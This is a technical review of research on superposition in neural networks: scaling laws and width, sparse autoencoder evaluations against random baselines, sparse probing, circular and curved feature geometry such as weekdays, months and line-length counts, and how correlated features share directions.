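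Rows of nonzero length are also weak evidence that a model represents every token in a useful way. In a head without biases, a row of zeros gives its token a score of zero on every input, which doesn't make the token improbable. Lowering a rare token's probability takes a nonzero row that gives the token negative scores. Liu and colleagues mention this possibility. The lengths also don't measure how accurately a decoder could recover anything about the token, which is the other half of the definition of superposition.

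The problem with the loss exponent is that larger models are usually deeper as well as wider. The Chinchilla exponent comes from rewriting a known relationship between loss and parameter count in terms of width, so any theory that predicts that relationship also predicts the exponent. Liu and colleagues accept that some of the loss must come from limited processing in the layers, and assume this part falls at a similar rate.

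Several other theories predict that loss depends on width. Liu and colleagues cite one in which many parameters perform the same task with independent errors, so averaging makes the loss inversely proportional to width. They argue that this theory applies mainly to models with more parameters than they need. *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (Enoch and Dohmatob, 2026) studies a model that predicts each token only from the previous one, using fixed random directions for the tokens. The paper's formulas for the loss depend on width, vocabulary size and the exponent of the token frequencies, and they closely matched experiments on two text datasets. Limited width can therefore produce a scaling law even if training never adjusts the directions.

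Shi and colleagues similarly conclude that the measurements support one interpretation of the language model head but don't identify what causes the loss to scale throughout the network.

### Separating width from depth

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, tried to separate the contributions of width and depth. For models that have finished training, they write the loss as

L = c_m / m + c_l / l + L_0

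where l is the number of layers, c_m and c_l are coefficients to be fitted, and L_0 is the loss that no model could avoid. A further term covers unfinished training. They fixed the exponents in advance and fitted only the coefficients.

The formula agreed well with the Pythia models, but Liu and Gore left out the two smallest, so this part of the fit used three coefficients for six models. They call the evidence for width and depth from this family less conclusive than the evidence for training time. The Chinchilla models, which cover more combinations of width and depth, also fitted well. In a third family, Farseer, width is exactly proportional to depth, so the width and depth terms merge into one and no analysis of the losses can separate them.

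Fixing the exponents shows only that the data are compatible with 1/m and doesn't rule out other values. Liu and Gore present their view as a hypothesis and describe the opposing one as mainstream. The mainstream view is that models learn common things first, and that the loss follows a power law because the frequencies in the data follow one too.

A more direct approach is to change the width while keeping the number of parameters fixed. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws*, using small language models in 152 shapes across twelve sizes, from 0.3 million to 50 million parameters. A wider model of the same size has fewer layers. The best depth grew as the number of parameters to the power 0.46. Since the number of parameters is roughly proportional to depth times width squared, the best width grew only as the power 0.27. Liu and Gore's formula predicts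 1/3 for both powers. The formula is meant for large models, so this mismatch doesn't refute it, but it is a reason not to apply the formula to models of every size.

Sun and colleagues also measured a quantity F, which is large when the outputs respond strongly to small input changes and when the responses to different inputs share directions. From 10 million parameters upwards, the shapes with lower loss had lower F, with a correlation of at least 0.95 at each size. At 1 million and 1.6 million parameters, the correlation was slightly negative. They link F to superposition but stress that it doesn't count features, and it combines the strength of the responses with their overlap. The correlation could therefore just mean that models with less erratic outputs predict better.

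Experiments that change the proposed cause would be more informative than further fits. One could train language models of equal depth on artificial text whose token frequencies have α = 1.8. If the toy model applies, the loss from limited width should fall with an exponent of about 1.6 instead of 1. One could also keep the width fixed, vary the overlaps by changing the weight decay on the head, and check whether the loss changes by the predicted amount.

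### Rare concepts and larger autoencoders

The toy model also predicts that, at a given width, a network represents common features and drops sufficiently rare ones. Sparse autoencoders show a similar-looking pattern. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained autoencoders with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million directions on the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. The rarer a concept was in text, the larger an autoencoder generally had to be to contain a direction for it.

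This threshold is a property of the autoencoder, because the language model was the same throughout. Suppose the i-th most common concept has a frequency proportional to 1/i, and an autoencoder with K directions represents the K most common concepts. The rarest of these has a frequency proportional to 1/K, so ten times as many directions lower the threshold tenfold. The language model's own threshold depends on its width and training, and training a larger autoencoder on the model doesn't change it.

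Templeton and colleagues found that Claude 3 Sonnet could name all the boroughs of London, but even their largest autoencoder had directions for only about 60 percent of them. The model's ability to name the boroughs doesn't alone show that it stored each one along a single direction.

Evidence from known features supports the same point more clearly. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated artificial activations from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They trained four kinds of sparse autoencoder, which differ in how they limit the number of active directions. Each had 3,200 directions and a target of 20 active ones, matching the data.

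In one version of the data, the features' frequencies ranged from about 1 in 16 to about 1 in 300,000. All four autoencoders reproduced 71 percent of the variance in the activations, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true features, and the best recovered 43 percent. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common. The rare features were built into the activations too, so it would have been wrong to conclude from these results that they were missing.

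With this distribution, the most common 9 percent of features account for about 59 percent of all feature activations, and the most common 23 percent for about 90 percent. An autoencoder can therefore reproduce most of the variance while missing most of the features, which helps explain the high score for variance.

Even when all features were equally common, three of the four kinds of autoencoder recovered almost none of them, although they still reproduced about two thirds of the variance. The fourth, TopK, recovered 99.9 percent of the features. TopK keeps a fixed number of directions active on every input, whereas BatchTopK, one of the three that failed, fixes the number only on average over many inputs. BatchTopK found a close match for only 3 of the 3,200 features, so this seemingly small change in the method determined whether the features were recovered.

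If the threshold stopped falling as the autoencoder grew, that would be better evidence about the language model, but it could also reflect a shortage of training data. Korznikov and colleagues trained the autoencoders in their language-model experiments on 500 million tokens. A concept that occurs once in 100 million tokens would appear about five times in that data, which is probably too few for the autoencoder to learn a direction for it.

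### Probing for shared neurons

Sparse probing tests how many neurons a network uses for a property that the researcher names in advance. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts from the activations whether the input has the property, such as being in French. A sparse probe is limited to k neurons. If it works well with k = 1, a single neuron carries most of the information, but if it needs many neurons, the information is spread across them.

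Gurnee and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, applied this test to more than 100 properties in seven language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In early layers, the researchers found many properties spread over combinations of neurons, which they attributed to superposition. Some neurons in middle layers seemed dedicated to higher-level properties of the context. On average, properties were concentrated in fewer neurons in larger models, but this was not true of every property.

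The pattern in early layers matches what Elhage and colleagues described in first-layer neurons, and the evidence for it comes from testing named properties instead of from an impression of what each neuron does. However, it doesn't show that the models represent more features than they have neurons. The probes tested far fewer properties than a layer has neurons, and perpendicular features would also spread over many neurons if they weren't aligned with the neuron axes. Conversely, a neuron that predicts French text well may respond to other things that nobody tested.

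Later studies apply sparse probing to an autoencoder's directions as well as to neurons. The test selects the direction that best separates inputs with a property from those without it, and high accuracy is supposed to show that the autoencoder isolated the property. Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained autoencoders with versions whose output directions stayed fixed at random values. In one setting, both scored 0.70 when the probe could use only one direction, while guessing would score 0.50.

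Korznikov and colleagues suggest that the scores are inflated because some of the tens of thousands of directions will match a property by chance. Chance may not be the full explanation. Their autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, had 73,728 directions in 2,304 dimensions. If these were uniformly random, the one closest to a given property's direction would typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.09 with it. The part of the autoencoder that decides when each direction is active was still trained, and it may have learned to respond to the property even with a random output direction. In either case, the accuracy doesn't show that the output direction is the feature's direction, which a test of the toy model's geometry requires.

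### Baselines for sparse autoencoders

Korznikov and colleagues used three kinds of constrained autoencoder as baselines. The first froze its output directions at random values. The second could adjust each output direction but had to keep its cosine similarity with the random starting direction at 0.8 or above. The third had frozen input weights, which largely predetermine the contexts in which each direction is active. They trained these and ordinary autoencoders on activations from the middle of Gemma-2-2B.

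Four common evaluations gave similar scores for the fully trained autoencoders and for baselines that stayed near their random starting directions:

| Evaluation | Fully trained | Held near random start |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance reproduced | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of written descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Sparse probing | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing of facts | 0.72 | 0.73 |

To score the descriptions, one language model summarised what activates a direction, and another used the summary to predict which of 100 texts would activate it. Half of the texts activated the direction, so guessing would score 0.50. The editing test changes one attribute of a subject, such as the country Paris is in, and checks that others, such as the language spoken in Paris, stay the same.

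The results show that high scores on these evaluations don't guarantee that an autoencoder found the true features. Trained directions may still be better than random ones, because a unit vector can keep a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting direction and also have a similarity of 0.6 with any given direction perpendicular to the starting one. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so 0.6 would be a substantial match with a real feature.

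The fully frozen versions are a stricter baseline, and they did noticeably worse on some evaluations. With frozen output directions, an autoencoder reproduced 58 percent of the variance instead of 85 percent, and scored between 0.57 and 0.62 on editing instead of about 0.73. It did nearly as well as a trained autoencoder only on sparse probing. Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a criticism of the evaluations rather than a rejection of sparse autoencoders.

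Tests of the toy model that use an autoencoder should repeat the analysis with frozen directions and report the difference. Repeating it on a language model with random weights would show how much of the result comes from the text and the method rather than from the language model's training. Repeating it with several random seeds and dictionary sizes would show whether the autoencoder finds the same directions each time.

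These controls don't show what the method would find if the prediction were true. To test this, a researcher can create artificial activations with a similar number of dimensions and range of frequencies, once with the predicted structure and once with random directions. If the structure appears in the autoencoder's features in both cases or in neither, the autoencoder's result on the language model isn't evidence for or against the prediction.

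### A phase diagram for a language model

A phase diagram for a language model would require the frequency and importance of many features, and a reliable way to tell which regime each feature is in. None of the language-model studies above produced such a diagram, and Shi and colleagues' 2026 discussion of phase diagrams covers only toy models. Someone may still have measured one.

The tokens in Liu and colleagues' study come closest, because their frequencies and directions are known. But all of them had rows of substantial length, so there was no boundary between dropped and represented tokens to map. Frequency and importance also can't vary independently here, because a token that occurs ten times as often contributes to the average training loss ten times as often. The tokens therefore lie along a single line through the diagram.

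Elhage and colleagues proposed another source of known features, a model without superposition. Even if it performed poorly, its features could serve as a reference for finding the same features in an ordinary model. A more limited option would be to add invented facts to the training text. The experimenter could choose how often each fact appears and how heavily the loss weights errors on it, then train models of several widths. Recall tests would show which facts each model dropped. To determine whether a remembered fact shares a dimension, the experimenter would still have to estimate its direction and every direction that overlaps with it.

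## Adding correlated features and comparing the shapes with language models

The feature directions researchers have found in language models look rather different from the polytopes of the toy model. When features are independent, the ReLU output model spreads their directions apart and tends to produce negative overlaps rather than positive ones. Researchers studying language models report clusters of related features with similar directions, days and months that form circles, and numbers that lie along curves.

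This mismatch could mean that language models don't share dimensions the way the toy model does. But the toy model was also trained on independent features, which coincide only by chance, whereas words such as "December" and "Christmas" tend to occur together.

### Circles of days and months

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for features that need more than one dimension. They took sparse autoencoders for two open language models, GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, and grouped the learned directions that had high cosine similarity. They then reconstructed the activations from one group at a time and examined the planes in which the reconstructions varied most. The days of the week and the months each formed a circle in the right order in both models, as did the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2.

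Two unrelated features can also fill a plane, so Engels and colleagues tested whether each pattern could be split into separate features. They checked whether rotating the axes could make the two coordinates statistically independent, and measured the share of points that a narrow straight band could cover. A high share suggests separate features that are never active together. Out of 1,000 groups in GPT-2, the three circles ranked 9th, 15th and 28th on a combination of the two tests.

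The method accounts for part of this picture. Grouping directions by similarity guarantees that each group contains similar directions, so such groups aren't evidence that clusters are common. Engels and colleagues picked the planes that showed the circles most clearly, usually those of the second and third principal components. Their tests use only the positions of the points, so they can't distinguish one circular variable from seven separate features that the model has compressed into a plane.

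Engels and colleagues tested whether models use the circles by giving them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 questions about days correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29. The researchers then moved the activation for the named day to another day's position on the circle and replaced the rest of that activation with its average over all prompts. In early layers, this shifted the models' answers almost as much as replacing the whole activation. These models can therefore identify the named day from its position on the circle alone.

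The models may not do the arithmetic by going around the circle. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) cites work by Feucht and colleagues (2026) as showing that a model can represent cyclic concepts in a circle without computing with it. GPT-2 also has the circle of days but got only 8 of the 49 questions right, about as many as it would by guessing, so skill at this task can't be what produced its circle.

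Engels and colleagues also suggested that the circle may represent time continuously, because in Mistral 7B "very late on Monday" lay slightly towards Tuesday. Gupta and colleagues reproduced such shifts in Llama-3.1-8B but found them small. Clock times shifted a day's position by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" shifted it about as far as clock times did.

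They then tested whether the shift carries information about time. With prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. A change of equal size outside the plane of the circle, along the direction that separated late times from early ones, changed the prediction by one to two hours. The model represents the time of day, but not by position on the circle.

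Other measurements also support seven separate states. When Gupta and colleagues moved an early-layer activation around the circle at constant speed, the output hardly changed near each day and changed quickly in between. With prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", the activation moved inwards along the line for one of the two days instead of towards a point between them. One-dimensional features, each with its own direction and a varying strength, would behave this way. However, the researchers caution that low sensitivity may not reliably identify naturally occurring activations. Weekdays are also discrete, so the result may not apply to colours or numbers.

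### Curves and clusters

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied a quantity with many more values, the number of characters in the current line of text. A model has to track this count to predict the next line break in text that wraps at a fixed width. The researchers averaged the early activations of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, for each count from 1 to 150. Six dimensions captured 95 percent of the variance among these averages, which formed a twisting curve.

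The team had first noticed the curve through ten directions learned by a crosscoder, a variant of the sparse autoencoder that covers several layers at once. Each direction was active over a range of counts, such as 35 to 55, and usually two were active at a time. Together, the ten closely reproduced the curve. Counting learned directions would give ten features, although the model tracks one variable.

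Interventions showed that the model uses these six dimensions. Removing them noticeably worsened its predictions only where the next token was a line break. Replacing the average activation for one count with the average for another changed whether the model broke the line. Whether the curve is smooth is less certain, because averaging hides how far individual activations are from it. Classifiers that estimated the count from single activations were typically off by about five characters.

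Nearby counts have similar directions, more distant counts have negative overlaps, and still more distant counts have positive overlaps again. Gurnee and colleagues call this pattern ringing and regard it as interference from packing many vectors into few dimensions. They reproduced it in a simulation of 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, where each point attracted its six nearest neighbours on either side and repelled all the others. Repulsion alone would resemble the problem that the toy model solves for independent features. The attraction between neighbours holds the points in a curve, but the simulation assumes this attraction and doesn't explain why nearby counts should be similar.

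The evidence for clusters comes largely from sparse autoencoders. Prieto and colleagues cite Bricken and colleagues (2023) and the Claude 3 Sonnet study by Templeton and colleagues, in which related features lay close together instead of having small overlaps. Such a cluster may be a single feature that the autoencoder has split. This explanation is plausible when the directions in the cluster all respond to nearly the same thing, but less so when they respond to recognisably different things, such as different sports.

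### Correlated inputs in the 2022 experiments

Elhage and colleagues had already trained a few small networks on correlated features. They grouped the features into sets and used a single random draw to decide whether the features in a set were all active or all zero. The values of active features were still independent. In an anticorrelated set, at most one feature could be active at a time.

With two correlated pairs in two dimensions, the network placed the members of each pair at right angles, so that each feature lay opposite a member of the other pair. The loss formulas for antipodal pairs explain this arrangement. If the members of a correlated pair were opposite each other, they would partly cancel every time the pair was active, and the total loss would be 2p/3, where p is the probability that a pair is active. When members of different pairs are opposite each other, errors occur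 only when both pairs are active, and the total loss is 2p²/3, which is 20 times smaller at p = 0.05.

Anticorrelated features took opposite directions for the same reason. If two features are never active together, an antipodal pair reproduces both without error, however dense the data is.

The preference for right angles also appeared in a larger network, with two sets of ten correlated features in ten dimensions. Within each set, the features' directions were nearly perpendicular, and almost all the overlap was between the sets. Elhage and colleagues suggested that real networks might likewise have little superposition among the features that are active on a particular kind of input. Standard methods such as principal component analysis would then work on those inputs.

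Six features in three correlated pairs can't all be at right angles to each other in two dimensions. When the data was sparse enough, the features formed a hexagon with the members of each pair side by side. As the data became denser, the pairs merged one after another. A merged pair has a single direction that represents the sum of its two features, and the network loses the difference between them.

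| Density p | Arrangement of the three pairs |
|---|---|
| up to about 0.05 | hexagon, no pair merged |
| about 0.05 to 0.15 | one pair merged |
| about 0.15 to 0.2 | two pairs merged |
| about 0.25 to 0.5 | all three merged |
| above about 0.5 | closest to principal component analysis |

Suppose that two features are always active together, with independent values distributed uniformly between 0 and 1. Their sum then accounts for seven eighths of their total squared value, and their difference for one eighth. Merging the features by storing only their sum gives a loss of p/12, where p is the probability that the pair is active, compared with p/3 for storing one feature and dropping the other.

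Elhage and colleagues saw this as a trade-off between superposition, which sparsity favours, and principal component analysis, which correlation favours. Data that is both sparse and correlated can produce a mixture of the two.

### When interference helps

In these experiments, correlated features overlap when the model has too few dimensions for a better arrangement. Prieto and colleagues argue that the overlap can be useful, because when two features usually occur together, one is evidence for the other.

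A small example shows how. Suppose two words each occur in 10 percent of passages, and whenever one occurs, the other does too with a probability of 80 percent. Both then occur in 8 percent of passages, and each occurs without the other in 2 percent. The inputs are 1 or 0, and a ReLU output model without biases has one dimension for the two words:

| Weights | Outputs when both occur | Outputs when only the first occurs | Expected loss |
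|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 0] | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 | 0.10 |
| [1, −1] | 0 and 0 | 1 and 0 | 0.16 |
| [1/√2, 1/√2] | 1 and 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.02 |

The aligned directions do best by a wide margin. Each word contributes only 0.5 to its own output, and the other word supplies the missing 0.5 through interference. If the words were independent and equally common, the antipodal pair would do better, with a loss of 0.02 compared with 0.09 for aligned directions. In this example, aligned directions do better than the antipodal pair when the probability that one word accompanies the other exceeds one third.

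The drawback is a false signal of 0.5 when only one word occurs. A negative bias can remove it. With weights [1, 1] and biases of −1, both outputs are still 1 when both words occur, but they are 0 when only one does. The absent word no longer gets a false signal, but the word that occurs gets no signal either, which doubles the loss for these two words to 0.04.

The same reasoning extends to many features. Suppose the correlations are so strong that all the data lies in a subspace with no more than m dimensions. A linear network can then reproduce every input exactly by keeping this subspace, and since feature i's own signal, ‖W_i‖² x_i, and the interference must add up to x_i,

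interference in feature i = (1 − ‖W_i‖²) x_i

The interference is a fixed fraction of the correct value. In the two-word example, this would hold exactly if the words always occurred together. Text lies only approximately in such a subspace, so some harmful interference remains. A ReLU with a negative bias can suppress part of it.

Prieto and colleagues define linear superposition to separate the two ways of handling interference. A feature in superposition is in linear superposition if a linear decoder can recover it to within the chosen tolerance, and in nonlinear superposition if only a nonlinear decoder can recover it that well. Independent sparse features stored as antipodal pairs are in nonlinear superposition, because the best linear decoder explains only half the variance of each.

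Weight decay favours the linear kind. A network that relies on the ReLU to filter interference needs columns of about unit length, so their squared lengths add up to roughly the number of features it represents. If the network projects the data onto an m-dimensional subspace, the squared lengths add up to only m. In the example, the aligned weights have a total squared length of 1 and the antipodal pair has 2. A narrow network also favours shared directions more strongly, because it has too few dimensions to handle each feature separately.

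Prieto and colleagues first tested this on artificial data with 12 features, correlated like the months of the year. With fewer than six hidden dimensions, the ReLU network learned the same circle as a linear network. With six to ten dimensions, it formed antipodal pairs, and at 12, each feature had its own direction. Six dimensions are just enough for six antipodal pairs, so the circle appeared only when the network was too narrow for them. The same data and loss can therefore produce either polytopes or circles, depending on the network's width.

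Correlated features become perpendicular if there is enough room and share directions if there isn't, which reconciles helpful interference with the preference for right angles reported in 2022. Shi and colleagues likewise conclude that the outcome depends on the full distribution of the features and the training objective, not on correlation alone.

### Words from Wikipedia

To get realistic correlations, Prieto and colleagues used the Wikipedia data, in which each of 10,000 common words is a feature. They left out the most common words, such as prepositions. They trained a ReLU output model on about 1.6 million inputs, each covering 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs.

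With 200 hidden dimensions, the words' directions formed clusters for categories such as verbs, proper names and sports. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions but returned when the researchers added weight decay, as their account predicts. The researchers plotted the clusters with UMAP, which draws high-dimensional points in a plane while trying to keep near neighbours together, and can exaggerate the gaps between groups. Two other plotting methods also showed clusters, but they too prioritise keeping near neighbours together, so comparing the average cosine similarity within and between categories would be a stronger check.

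The months formed a circle in a network with 1,000 dimensions. In the data, January appears with December and February more often than with August. Principal component analysis of the raw month data already produces the circle. A linear decoder recovered the months with an average R² of 0.98, and no month was perpendicular to all the others.

Seasonal words lay near the months they occur with. When "Christmas" was the only active word, the network's output for it was about 0.2, and words such as "December" raised that output towards 1. When all twelve months occurred in a passage, their contributions to "Christmas" nearly cancelled, because directions spread evenly around a circle sum to zero.

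"Beatles" depended on context even more. The network hardly responded to the word alone, but in passages it recovered the word with an R² above 0.5. In 81 percent of the passages containing the word, the output was more accurate than for the word alone. A negative bias kept the output low when related words occurred without "Beatles", much as in the two-word example with biases of −1.

These results show that interference can help in a network with known features, but only some of the words are in linear superposition. Using an R² threshold of 0.5 on a network with 800 dimensions, Prieto and colleagues counted 522 words in linear superposition, the most frequent ones, and 4,073 in nonlinear superposition. The 522 words are fewer than the 800 dimensions, so the network represents more features than it has dimensions only if we count the words that need a nonlinear decoder.

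Words can also cluster by meaning when the network stores them poorly, as those with an R² below 0.3 did. The network had learned roughly what kind of passage such a word belongs to, but not whether the word was there. These words fail the recoverability test, so their clusters shouldn't count as evidence of superposition, even though a plot of their directions looks much the same as one for recoverable words.

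The strength of the effect depends on how much text goes into each input, which the experimenters chose. Longer passages contained more words from common themes, so fewer principal components accounted for 95 percent of the variance, and a linear decoder could reproduce more of the network's output. A language model has no obvious counterpart to this setting.

### Does the same shape have the same cause?

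Features mean different things in the Wikipedia experiment and in a language model, which makes the shapes harder to compare. A Wikipedia input can contain several months, while a single weekday token names only one day. If two days were never active together, the toy model would not explain why Monday lies next to Tuesday. The explanation can still apply if the activation also carries information about the surrounding passage, which may mention several days.

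Prieto and colleagues also found clusters and a circle of months in a small transformer, the type of network used for language models. However, they trained it to report which words had occurred so far in the text. That task is close to the original one of reconstructing a list of words, so the result isn't strong evidence about networks that predict the next token.

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive circles without reconstructing a list of active features at all. They study word embedding models, which assign one vector to each word and learn only from how often words occur near each other. In these models, the overlap between the vectors of words i and j approximates

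M_ij ≈ log( P_ij / (P_i P_j) )

where P_i is the frequency of word i and P_ij is the frequency with which the two occur together. M_ij is positive if they do so more often than chance predicts.

For months, M_ij depends mostly on how far apart the two months are in the year. The eigenvectors of any matrix with this property are sine and cosine waves around the year. The slowest pair of waves gives month k the coordinates cos(2πk/12) and sin(2πk/12), which place the months on a circle, and faster waves add ripples. Sequences that don't wrap around, such as historical years, produce an open curve with similar ripples. Karkada and colleagues found that these predicted shapes closely matched both word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the internal representations of a large language model.

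The derivation assumes that the vectors have enough dimensions to reproduce M exactly, so the circle doesn't result from a shortage of dimensions. In the artificial months data, by contrast, the circle disappeared once the network had room for every month. One could compare language models of increasing width, trained on the same text, and check whether the months become perpendicular. If the circle persisted at every width, compression would be a poor explanation for it. If it faded, the result would be harder to interpret, since wider models also differ in other ways.

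Karkada and colleagues also removed every sentence in which two months occurred together from the data and trained word embeddings on the rest. With a moderate number of dimensions, the months still formed their circle. Many other words, such as those for weather and holidays, vary with the time of year, and their statistics are enough to put the months in order. The circle therefore comes from a large group of words, and an experiment that altered only the months' direct correlations would wrongly suggest that correlations don't matter.

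### The objection that geometry carries meaning

Ivanov and colleagues distinguish incidental from structural interference. Incidental interference occurs when a network packs unrelated features into the same dimensions because they rarely occur together. Marine biology and abstract algebra, for example, might share dimensions. Structural interference reflects a relationship the network relies on, such as the order of the days. A method that returns only a list of separate directions would discard that relationship, and treating all overlap as a side effect of compression would overlook the function of structural interference.

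Prieto and colleagues accept that some circles have a purpose. They distinguish presence-coding features, which indicate that something is there, from value-coding features, which give a quantity such as an angle or a coordinate. To show that value-coding features can produce shapes without correlated inputs, they trained one network to add numbers modulo 113 and another to give the direction from one American city to another. Each pair of numbers or cities appeared only once, so no inputs occurred together more often than others.

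The addition network developed circles and the city network developed a map. A linear probe fitted on some cities predicted the coordinates of the others with an R² of 0.98. When the researchers kept only the dimensions that encoded coordinates, the city network's accuracy fell from 98 to 93 percent, and when they removed those dimensions, it fell to 22 percent. The map exists because the task needs coordinates, so calling its overlaps interference would explain little.

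Character counting in Claude 3.5 Haiku looks similar. To detect that a line is nearly full, the model has to compare the current count with the width of earlier lines. Gurnee and colleagues found that some attention heads, which combine information from different tokens, rotate the curve for one quantity relative to the curve for the other. This aligns each count with a line width slightly above it, and the cosine similarity between matching positions rises from at most about 0.25 to nearly 1. If the model stored each quantity along a single line, the same operation would only multiply the two values, and the result would have no peak near the end of the line.

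Superposition explains part of this geometry. The overlaps ring because the model uses only six dimensions, and they wouldn't need to ring if it used 150 perpendicular directions. But the need to save dimensions doesn't explain why neighbouring counts have similar directions, and the rotation is useful because of this similarity.

The case for structural interference is weaker for the days of the week, which Ivanov and colleagues use as an example. Word statistics alone can produce the circle of days, GPT-2 has the circle but can't do arithmetic with days, and the positions between days don't seem to represent times. Prieto and colleagues argue that a network can produce such circles by compressing one-dimensional features. Engels and colleagues instead propose that activations are sums of features that may each occupy several dimensions, which fits seven points on a circle equally well.

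The two explanations could also both be true, since a model could inherit a circle from word statistics and then learn to use it for arithmetic. An experiment could distinguish them by training small language models on text in which a fixed random shuffle exchanges the names of the months, while questions such as "Four months from January is" keep the calendar order. Word statistics would then favour the shuffled order around the circle, while arithmetic would favour the calendar order.
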